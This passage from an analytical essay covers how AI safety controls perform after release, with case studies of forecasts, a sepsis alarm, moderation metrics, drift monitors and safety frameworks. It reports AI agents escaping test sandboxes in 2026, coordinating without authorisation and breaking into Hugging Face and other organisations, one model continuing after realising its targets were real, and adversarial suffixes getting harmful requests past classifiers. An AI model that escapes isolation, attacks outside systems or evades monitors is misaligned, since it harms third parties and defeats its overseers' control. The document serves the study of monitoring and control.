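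The sample also leaves out many users, because Williams and colleagues included only people who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people planning something harmful may well prefer. The check after release leaves out the same traffic, so it can't detect worse behaviour there.

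Grader errors can go unnoticed for the same reason. If the graders miss half of the harmful replies both in the simulation and in live use, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

Each replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show what happens when a user rephrases a request after a refusal. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials. But most traffic comes from ordinary users, so the overall average may not change much even if persistent attackers succeed far more often.

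OpenAI developed the method, ran it on private data, graded the replies with its own models and published the results. Preregistration limits how much the company could adjust afterwards, but outsiders can't check the live rates.

### Turning a forecast into a target

Despite these limits, a forecast has an advantage over most test scores, because the developer can measure the same quantity after release. The forecast can therefore be both a condition for release and a target for live use.

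The developer first needs a margin for error. In the GPT-5.4 study, five of the 20 behaviours were more than twice as common as forecast, and none was less than half as common. The live rate was at most four times the forecast for every behaviour except calculator hacking. A developer with a similar record could require each forecast to be at most a quarter of the live rate it will accept. With a limit of 40 hateful replies per 100,000, it would release the model only if the forecast was 10 or fewer.

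Before release, the developer would deposit the forecast, the graders' instructions and the sampling rules with an outside body. The developer might then grade 700,000 live replies from the second and third weeks after release, the period that Williams and colleagues used. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, it would expect to count 280 hateful replies, enough to measure the rate to within about 5 per 100,000.

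If the live rate is above 40, the control has failed, and the developer must retrain the model or restrict its use. If the forecast was 8 and the live rate is 36, the model meets its target, but the rate is 4.5 times the forecast, so the margin was too small. As with a breached safety performance indicator, the developer should then withdraw the claim that its replays resemble live use until it has found the cause. It should also publish the previous model's live rate beside each forecast, because a simulation is only useful if it predicts the new rate better than the old rate does.

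The same procedure works badly for rarer harms. If the limit is 1 per 100,000 replies, the developer would expect only 7 cases in 700,000 replies from a model exactly at the limit, and a count of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 2.1 per 100,000.

When the developer improves the simulation, it also needs to keep the old measurement running for at least one release. Otherwise it may be unable to check its forecasts, as happened with GPT-5.5.

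## Records of controls in real use

Few developers publish both a control's test score and a measurement of its performance in real use. Medicine has more examples of paired results, partly because patients' outcomes become known. If a program wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, the illness usually appears in the hospital's records within days, and researchers can count the error. Developers of misuse classifiers seldom learn which of the conversations their classifier allowed were harmful.

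### A hospital alarm that did badly, then better

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold, staff get an alert.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83 from three sites. In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong measured 0.63 on its own patients. The review pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and got 0.65, meaning the model ranked a patient without sepsis above one with it in about a third of pairs. *Patient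 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results between hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion, but by then an alert was not much use. The e-mail layouts that may have helped Fomin's probes are the same kind of shortcut.

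The second version, released in 2022, can be tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. Epic's internal tests gave an AUC of 0.83–0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version:

| Health system | Live AUC | Threshold that gives 60% recall | Precision at that threshold |
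|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the live AUC roughly matched or exceeded the developer's figure. It was just below Epic's range at one health system, within it at another and above it at the other two. The old version ran silently on the same patients and had an AUC of 0.65–0.84, so easier patients can't explain the whole improvement. All four systems had tuned the new version beforehand, which probably made its training data more like the patients it later scored. The study therefore provides no evidence about hospitals that skip this tuning.

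A hospital would still have had trouble setting the alarm threshold from the AUC alone. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. At 60% recall, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not go on to meet the criteria for sepsis.

Even the 60% recall excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis patients. If they are counted as misses, recall there was about 42%.

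Measured performance also depends heavily on what counts as one case. The table treats each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues counted every score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, precision fell to 2–4%, or one correct alert in every 24 to 69. AUC was similarly lower by prediction (0.62) than by patient (0.86) in the 2026 preprint on patient-level and prediction-level evaluation.

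Medical outcomes are also an imperfect standard. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The alert would then help create the label that makes it correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring, but a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not be counted.

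By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version. More than 100 still used the first one, four years after the Michigan result.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

Language model developers can also learn about failures after release, though usually without outcomes as clear as these. In August 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but break OpenAI's rules after many more messages.

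A long conversation would be riskier than a short one even if the safeguards stayed equally strong throughout, because every reply is another chance of a failure. A developer could predict this added risk from a test on single messages. OpenAI also described the chance of a bad reply rising with each reply as the conversation goes on. Single-message tests can't detect this increase, however many messages they include.

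Once a developer knows about such a failure, it can build a test for it. By October, OpenAI had assembled long conversations based on real situations, choosing ones where models were likely to fail. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

How reassuring this is depends on whether a case is a whole conversation or a single reply. If 95% of conversations contain no bad reply, one in 20 contains at least one, but if 95% of replies are good and failures are independent, 64% of 20-reply conversations do. In 2026, OpenAI still described risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

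### Test scores beside live estimates

The October post also gives both test results and live estimates for the same change to a model, which is much rarer. For each of three subjects, OpenAI used automated graders to score replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations against its guidelines, and estimated how much less often live replies failed to comply fully after the change.

| Subject | Compliance in the test, earlier GPT-5 | Compliance in the test, new GPT-5 | Drop in test failures | Estimated drop in live failures |
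|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The drop in test failures is the percentage change between the two columns before it. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% of replies to 8%, a drop of 89%.

The test results correctly pointed to improvement on all three subjects, but overstated it on two. For every 100 bad live replies the earlier model gave about psychosis or mania, the test results imply 11 from the new model, while OpenAI's live estimate implies 35. For emotional reliance, the figures are 6 and about 20. On self-harm, the live improvement was slightly larger than the test suggested, but OpenAI introduced additional safeguards along with the new model, and its live estimate for self-harm includes their effect.

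The choice of test cases may explain some of the overstatement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the tests around cases that its existing models didn't handle well. If two models each fail on a random 10% of conversations, and a developer tests both only on the conversations that the first one failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the earlier model scored up to 77%, but this kind of selection tends to favour the newer model.

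OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. It gives no absolute error rate for live replies, so a 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The difference matters because even a rare problem affects many people at ChatGPT's size. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

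To make the live estimates, OpenAI first had to find the relevant conversations. It says it accepts some false positives to get useful recall. But if its detector misses people who express distress indirectly, and ChatGPT also responds worse to them, the estimated improvement will be too high.

The labels are uncertain as well. Mental health clinicians who rated more than 1,800 replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These reductions are similar to the live estimates but use a different baseline, so they can't confirm those estimates.

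This is decent evidence that the change helped, but much weaker evidence of how many bad replies remain. Similarly, the live refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers were below the forecast, but they don't show how many attacks got through.

### What a moderation report counts as an error

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their live automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia, who studied how to audit these systems by sampling, note that the law doesn't define "accuracy" or specify which posts platforms should measure it on. They argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall.

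A filter's reported error rate can depend heavily on how the platform defines it. Suppose a filter removes 100,000 posts in six months, users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 posts. The error rate is 1% if the platform divides restored posts by all removals, which lets it advertise 99% accuracy, but 25% if it divides them by appeals.

Neither figure is the share of removals that were wrong, because many people don't appeal. If reviewers read a random sample of the removed posts and judged 8% harmless, the filter would have wrongly removed about 8,000 posts, eight times as many as the platform restored. A platform that calculates its error rate from appeals could also lower that rate by making appeals harder.

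All three calculations also leave out harmful posts the filter missed. If there were 100,000 of these, the filter would have caught 92,000 of 192,000 harmful posts, a recall of 48%, and its advertised accuracy would still be 99%.

### Two companies' test environments in July 2026

Incidents can expose failures that no test set contained. In two incidents in 2026, the control that failed was the barrier around an environment where a company tests its models. Each raises the question of whether anyone had measured that barrier under the conditions in which it failed.

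To measure its models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block such work for customers and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how models working as agents got out through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

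OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the sandbox is unlikely to have had a record of withstanding such an attack. The company already had security tests and red-team exercises, and now plans to have its own models test the isolation regularly.

A faulty benchmark seems to have put the sandbox under extra strain. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Testing only on tasks that agents could solve might have made the sandbox look secure.

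OpenAI's second line of defence, monitoring, did raise alarms. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents misusing the internal service, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, made fixes, and resumed cyber testing two days later. Agents then exploited a different flaw. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

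A confusion table would count the June alert as a catch, but a measure of the whole control should count it as a failure because the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a different process at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. A monitor with excellent measured recall can still fail to protect anyone if its users have learned to disregard it.

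In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. OpenAI also says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them on a case it had already studied closely. They resemble a high score on a validation set with one example. To estimate how well the monitor would do next time, OpenAI would need to test it on different kinds of misbehaviour and count its false alarms on ordinary runs. False alarms matter because staff received an alert in June and judged that the run could continue.

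OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had turned off its misuse classifiers and relied on isolation. The test environment belonged to a partner, Irregular. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other, its machines had internet access, which neither company had noticed.

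The control was missing rather than defeated. Anthropic says that carefully validating internet access before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem. It later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

The models' safety training was still in place, but the prompt told them that they had no internet access, which is an unusual condition for a test of safety training. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded in its written reasoning that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

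### Why these incidents don't give a failure rate

Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. This average is a poor estimate of how often isolation fails, because four of the six runs hit the same organisation in the same faulty scenario and so weren't independent. The rate could also be far higher than average in three of the scenarios, where something about the set-up led the model towards real systems.

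Anthropic also found these runs only through a deliberate review, which it began on 23 July, though the earliest incidents dated from April. Before then, it had generally run automated checks on only a sample of test records. A random 1% sample of runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions either.

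Anthropic's later review of its internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems in tests that used the company's own sandbox software. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is useful evidence that the barrier held, but setting an upper limit on the failure rate would require the number of independent runs and some idea of how hard the models had tried to get out.

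Companies also influence how much outsiders learn after an incident. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's handling of the matter. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR's staff spent six days at the company and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

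METR has since asked for much wider access in such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then reproduce a failure many times and measure how often it occurs under stated conditions. Until investigators have this access, a company that has reported no incidents may have better controls than OpenAI and Anthropic, or it may not have done a search as large as the one that covered 141,006 runs.

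## Detecting that live inputs have changed

Investigations like these begin after something has gone wrong. Operators would rather have an earlier warning, but measuring a classifier's errors requires labels, which are scarce after release. Operators do have every live input and the score the classifier gave it, so they can check whether the inputs and scores have changed since validation. If they have changed, the validation result may no longer apply.

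### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm of this kind on four safety classifiers. Before monitoring starts, the operator records the classifier's scores on ordinary traffic and keeps them as a fixed reference. It then keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores, in which each new score replaces the oldest. After every new score, it measures how far the window has moved from the reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

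D = the largest value of |F<sub>recent</sub>(x) − F<sub>reference</sub>(x)| over all x,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. Suppose the reference scores are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the recent ones are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9:

| x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
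| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap is widest at x = 0.3, where it is 0.6, so D is 0.6. The share of scores above x is the classifier's flag rate when its threshold is x, so D is also the largest change in the flag rate at any threshold.

Some distance arises by chance even if nothing has changed. To set the alarm threshold, Leong simulated 50 streams of unchanged harmless prompts, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values. The threshold therefore depends mostly on the two most extreme streams, and Leong acknowledges that it is noisy.

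Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source. Four classifiers, five sources, two window sizes and 20 repeats gave 800 runs. The alarm sounded in every run, but in 68 it sounded before the change, and in 45 it also sounded on a matching stream in which nothing changed. Seven runs had both faults, so 694 (86.8%) had neither. In the runs with neither fault and a window of 100, the alarm sounded an average of 39.7 prompts after the change.

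The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. The table gives the average delay in prompts for four of the sources, over both window sizes, and the share of unchanged streams that raised an alarm:

| Classifier | Rephrased requests | Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
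| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking text that a program has optimised to lower a classifier's score. DeBERTa's monitor was slowest to detect such suffixes and Llama Guard's was fastest, so operators can't assume that one classifier's detection delays apply to another.

The false alarm rates are for streams of 500 prompts. A service with 10 million conversations a day has 20,000 streams of that length, so the same settings would produce roughly 400 to 1,900 false alarms a day. An operator would have to calibrate the alarm over a much longer period, which would make it somewhat less sensitive.

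### How large a change has to be

Leong's changes were also very large, since the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. Leong says that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of a loss of accuracy.

Real changes usually affect only part of the traffic. If a share ε of inputs changes, the flag rate at any threshold can move by at most ε, so the true distance can't exceed ε. In one of Leong's set-ups, the alarm threshold was 0.29 with 100 reference scores and 0.19 with 500. In a simulation, about 20% of prompts had to change before the monitor detected the change in 80% of streams.

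A larger window makes the monitor more sensitive. If the reference is very large and the score distribution hasn't changed, the distance exceeds about 1.36/√n by chance in 5% of windows of n scores. Lowering that threshold to 0.01, low enough to detect a change in 1% of traffic, takes about 18,500 scores. Detecting a doubling of misuse from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations would take about 18.5 billion scores, or five years of traffic at 10 million conversations a day.

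Harmful requests make up a small share of all traffic, so a monitor on all of it will mostly detect changes in ordinary use. Operators who care about misuse should run separate monitors on narrower streams where that share is larger, such as conversations about biology.

Another option is a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time instead of judging each window separately. In Leong's simulation, it detected a change in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts. But when the harmless traffic was more varied, one run gave false alarms on every stream and another on only 6.6% of streams. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results and makes no claim for the method.

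### Letting the classifier abstain

Leong also tested conformal abstention, which a classifier might use after an alarm, before anyone has new labels. It lets the classifier decline to decide when its score is too uncertain. Suppose an operator has 99 labelled requests and, for each one, calculates one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The 90th smallest of these values, say 0.3, becomes the cutoff. For a new request, the system keeps every label whose value is 0.3 or less. If the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.2, "harmless" has a value of 0.2 and "harmful" 0.8, so only "harmless" remains and the system acts on it. If the probability is 0.5, neither label remains and the system abstains, perhaps by passing the request to a person. It also abstains when both labels remain.

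As long as new requests resemble the labelled ones, the correct label will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. This share is the coverage, and it falls when the inputs change. To restore it, Leong used importance weighting, which gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new traffic. The results on rephrased harmful requests were mostly poor:

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, without weights | After, with weights |
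|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Leong traces the failures to the weights, which a small model estimated by learning to tell old inputs from new ones. It used the hundreds or thousands of internal values that each safety classifier produces per request. With so many values and only a few hundred examples, the model could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore scored every old example as nothing like the new traffic and gave each the minimum weight of 0.1, which has the same effect as using no weights.

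Part of this separation can come from overfitting. When Leong split unchanged requests to Text-Moderation into two random groups, the model trained to tell them apart was 94% accurate on its training examples but barely better than chance on others. Compressing the internal values to 32 numbers raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure the gain on other kinds of change.

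No weighting of the labelled examples, however good, could show how harmful requests score, because those examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained. This matters because a system can reach 100% coverage by keeping both labels for every request, without ever choosing between them.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

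An alarm that goes off at any change in scores will also go off at changes that do no damage. Leong calibrated a monitor for DeBERTa on one source of harmless prompts and then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Calibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%, so operators should calibrate on samples of their own traffic.

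The fifth source in the main test gives an accidental example. Leong had hidden harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts. The alarm still sounded within 25 to 47 prompts on average, because it was mostly detecting the harmless text.

An operator wants to know whether the classifier now makes more errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore calls a shift harmful only if the model's expected loss rises too far above its level under normal conditions.

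The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. Leong streamed harmful requests through the monitors with 22 adversarial suffixes that had got them past DeBERTa. DeBERTa's monitor detected the change in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of the requests scored about 0.01, like harmless ones. Llama Guard gave many of the same requests high scores, and its monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 runs. Monitoring a second classifier's scores may therefore help, but 22 reused examples are too few to estimate how often.

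A classifier that uses a model's internal values, such as a probe, can also fail when the developer updates the model, because the update may change what those values mean. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such updates by adding noise to the internal values behind a classifier of toxic comments. Its AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. But its average confidence (the probability it gave to the label it chose) fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched average confidence could easily have thought the classifier was still working.

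Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as tiny, equivalent to turning each list of values by about one degree. But their formula adds noise of size 0.02 to each of 896 values, which totals about 60% of the list's magnitude and would turn it by about 31 degrees. They didn't test real updates, so their study doesn't show how often a real update would do such damage.

They also didn't test a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor, which might have detected the change. With two labels, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so a drop of 0.12 in average confidence implies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at least 0.24. Chance alone would rarely produce a distance above 0.04 in a window of 1,000. The alarm would have shown that something had changed, but not that the classifier was now guessing.

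Developers know when they update the model, so they don't need an alarm for this kind of change. They can run the old labelled test cases through the new version and measure recall again without labelling anything new. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the number of errors directly from unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled test cases wrong, they choose a confidence threshold, say 0.7, so that exactly 100 test cases fall below it. If 180 of 1,000 live inputs then fall below 0.7, they estimate live accuracy at 82%.

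*MANO* (2024) instead uses the size of the classifier's raw outputs, on the theory that errors lie close to the boundary between two labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, designed an alarm that ignores harmless changes. They generate many variants of a classifier's final layer, all consistent with its training data, and measure the highest rate at which any variant's labels differ from the original's. The alarm sounds if this rate is higher on live inputs than nearly all the rates measured on familiar ones.

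Each method depends on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm:

| What the method uses | What it assumes about live use |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | Decisions made with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time |
| Share of inputs above a confidence level | The level that matched accuracy in the test still matches it |
| Disagreement between two separately trained copies | The copies disagree about as often as either is wrong |
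| Importance weighting | Only the mix of inputs has changed |
| Size of the raw outputs | Few inputs lie near the boundary, and errors are concentrated there |
| Disagreement among variants of the final layer | Variants disagree more on the inputs that cause errors |

The last assumption fails if all the variants have the same blind spot, as they might for a new phrasing that makes harmful requests look ordinary.

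Garg and colleagues' method beat the others in most of their tests. On several image collections, its estimates were within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. The error was about 7 points on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and about 7 to 18 points when images showed new kinds of object within familiar categories. New kinds of input are what the operator of a misuse classifier worries about. The method also estimates overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to recall when harm is rare.

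Any method of estimating live accuracy from unlabelled data needs assumptions about the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that the data determine live accuracy for every possible classifier only if the data and assumptions together determine how likely each label is for each input. Otherwise, different label probabilities fit the same unlabelled data, and some classifier's accuracy depends on which are correct, as with the enciphered conversations earlier. No method therefore works for every shift.

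The classifier from the first invented test shows how this can happen. It caught 80 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 40 of 400 harmless ones, for an overall flag rate of 24%. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two kinds of text, one it flags and one it lets through. If it flags only 12% of live requests, either of two changes could explain the drop. If the share of harmful requests has changed but the classifier still flags the same proportion of harmful and of harmless requests, about 3% of live requests are harmful and recall is still 80%. If the mix of the two kinds of text has changed but each kind is harmful as often as before, about 13% are harmful and recall is 63%.

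Collecting more traffic doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, for a related problem, that having more unlabelled inputs makes it possible to estimate their distribution more precisely, but not to determine which labels go with them.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm should therefore lead to fresh labels. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a full procedure on Llama Guard 3. They trained small probes to estimate when the classifier's decision is wrong, used them to correct its decisions, and monitored how many errors they predicted. They then gradually added exchanges from a category of harm that the probes hadn't trained on, until these made up 30% of traffic.

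The probes raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 exchanges from it had arrived. A plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, typically at 13.4%. In 90 unchanged streams, the monitor gave no false alarms, compared with 14 for the probes.

After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled 300 exchanges and updated the probes. They accepted the update if, on 300 other labelled exchanges, recall and wrongful blocking were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the change. If the update failed this test, they labelled more exchanges, up to 1,500 in total. This succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, usually with 600 labels. The other 21 would need the classifier itself to be retrained. They tried this once, and it worked after they also refitted the probes.

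The accepted updates raised recall in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. Many of these audits may have usefully confirmed that little was wrong.

Real audits would be harder than Sandoval and Topcu's study, which used a language model's labels and a dataset with plenty of harmful material. When harm is rare, a random sample of 300 conversations will almost certainly include no harmful ones, so reviewers would need stratified sampling, as in the audits described earlier. They could sample most heavily where the gap between old and new scores is widest.

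If the labels show that the classifier still scores harmful requests above harmless ones but all the scores have shifted, a new operating threshold can fix the problem, much as different hospitals needed different thresholds for the same sepsis model. If harmful and harmless scores overlap much more than before, no threshold will restore both recall and the false positive rate, and the classifier needs retraining.

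Until reviewers have labelled the live inputs, the developer should suspend its claim that the validation score describes live performance, as it would after a breached safety performance indicator. It doesn't have to shut down the product at every alarm. It might restrict answers in the affected area while reviewers work if the classifier guards against biological weapons, but it could reasonably keep the product running as usual if the classifier filters insults.

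Operators also have to be careful about which traffic they accept as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks in which, after each successful repair, they added the new category to the reference traffic. In the longest series, attack material eventually made up more than half of the reference. Two series ended with an attack that raised no alarm. Because labelling began only after an alarm, they couldn't confirm whether that attack had done any harm. Operators should keep the original reference for comparison and label a sample of traffic on a fixed schedule.

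## Targets in company frameworks, standards and law

A developer's promises and the law mostly determine how much of this checking it does after release. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that describes how they will find and limit the most serious risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. Very few of them set a numerical target for a safety control.

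### How twelve frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on the method of Campos and colleagues. One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for structured treatment with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

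| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 54% | 39% |

The last row shows the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best wording any of the twelve has adopted on each criterion. Of the study's four areas, this company would score lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and thresholds.

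Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Without a tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a control that stops 90% of attackers is good enough.

The scores cover only what companies wrote. A company could score well with a far too lenient threshold, or badly despite careful unpublished work. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own method, which it calls aspirational, and it helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Other assessors rank the companies differently. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The finding about tolerances is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check it by searching the frameworks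 for a number.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a system. The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries on a biology and chemistry benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a published benchmark. MASK asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to lie, and counts how often it contradicts a belief that it holds consistently.

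Neither condition has all the parts of the biology target set out earlier:

| Part | Restricted queries | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Implied: the model won't help users through the main steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | Implied: the model is honest enough for people to control |
| Metric | Share of restricted queries answered | Share of questions on which the model contradicts its beliefs |
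| Population of inputs | Unpublished queries, with no mention of jailbreaks | Published questions, with no mention of the model's settings |
| Threshold | Below 5% | Below 50% |
| Statistical confidence | None | None |
| Measuring procedure | None | None |
| Action on breach | Implied: no release | Implied: no release |

A model that refuses every question about biology would meet the first condition. The benchmark also contains harmless queries, so xAI could have added a limit on refusing those. It also didn't publish the number of queries. If there were 100 and a model answered four, it would pass with a measured rate of 4%, although its true rate could be about 9%.

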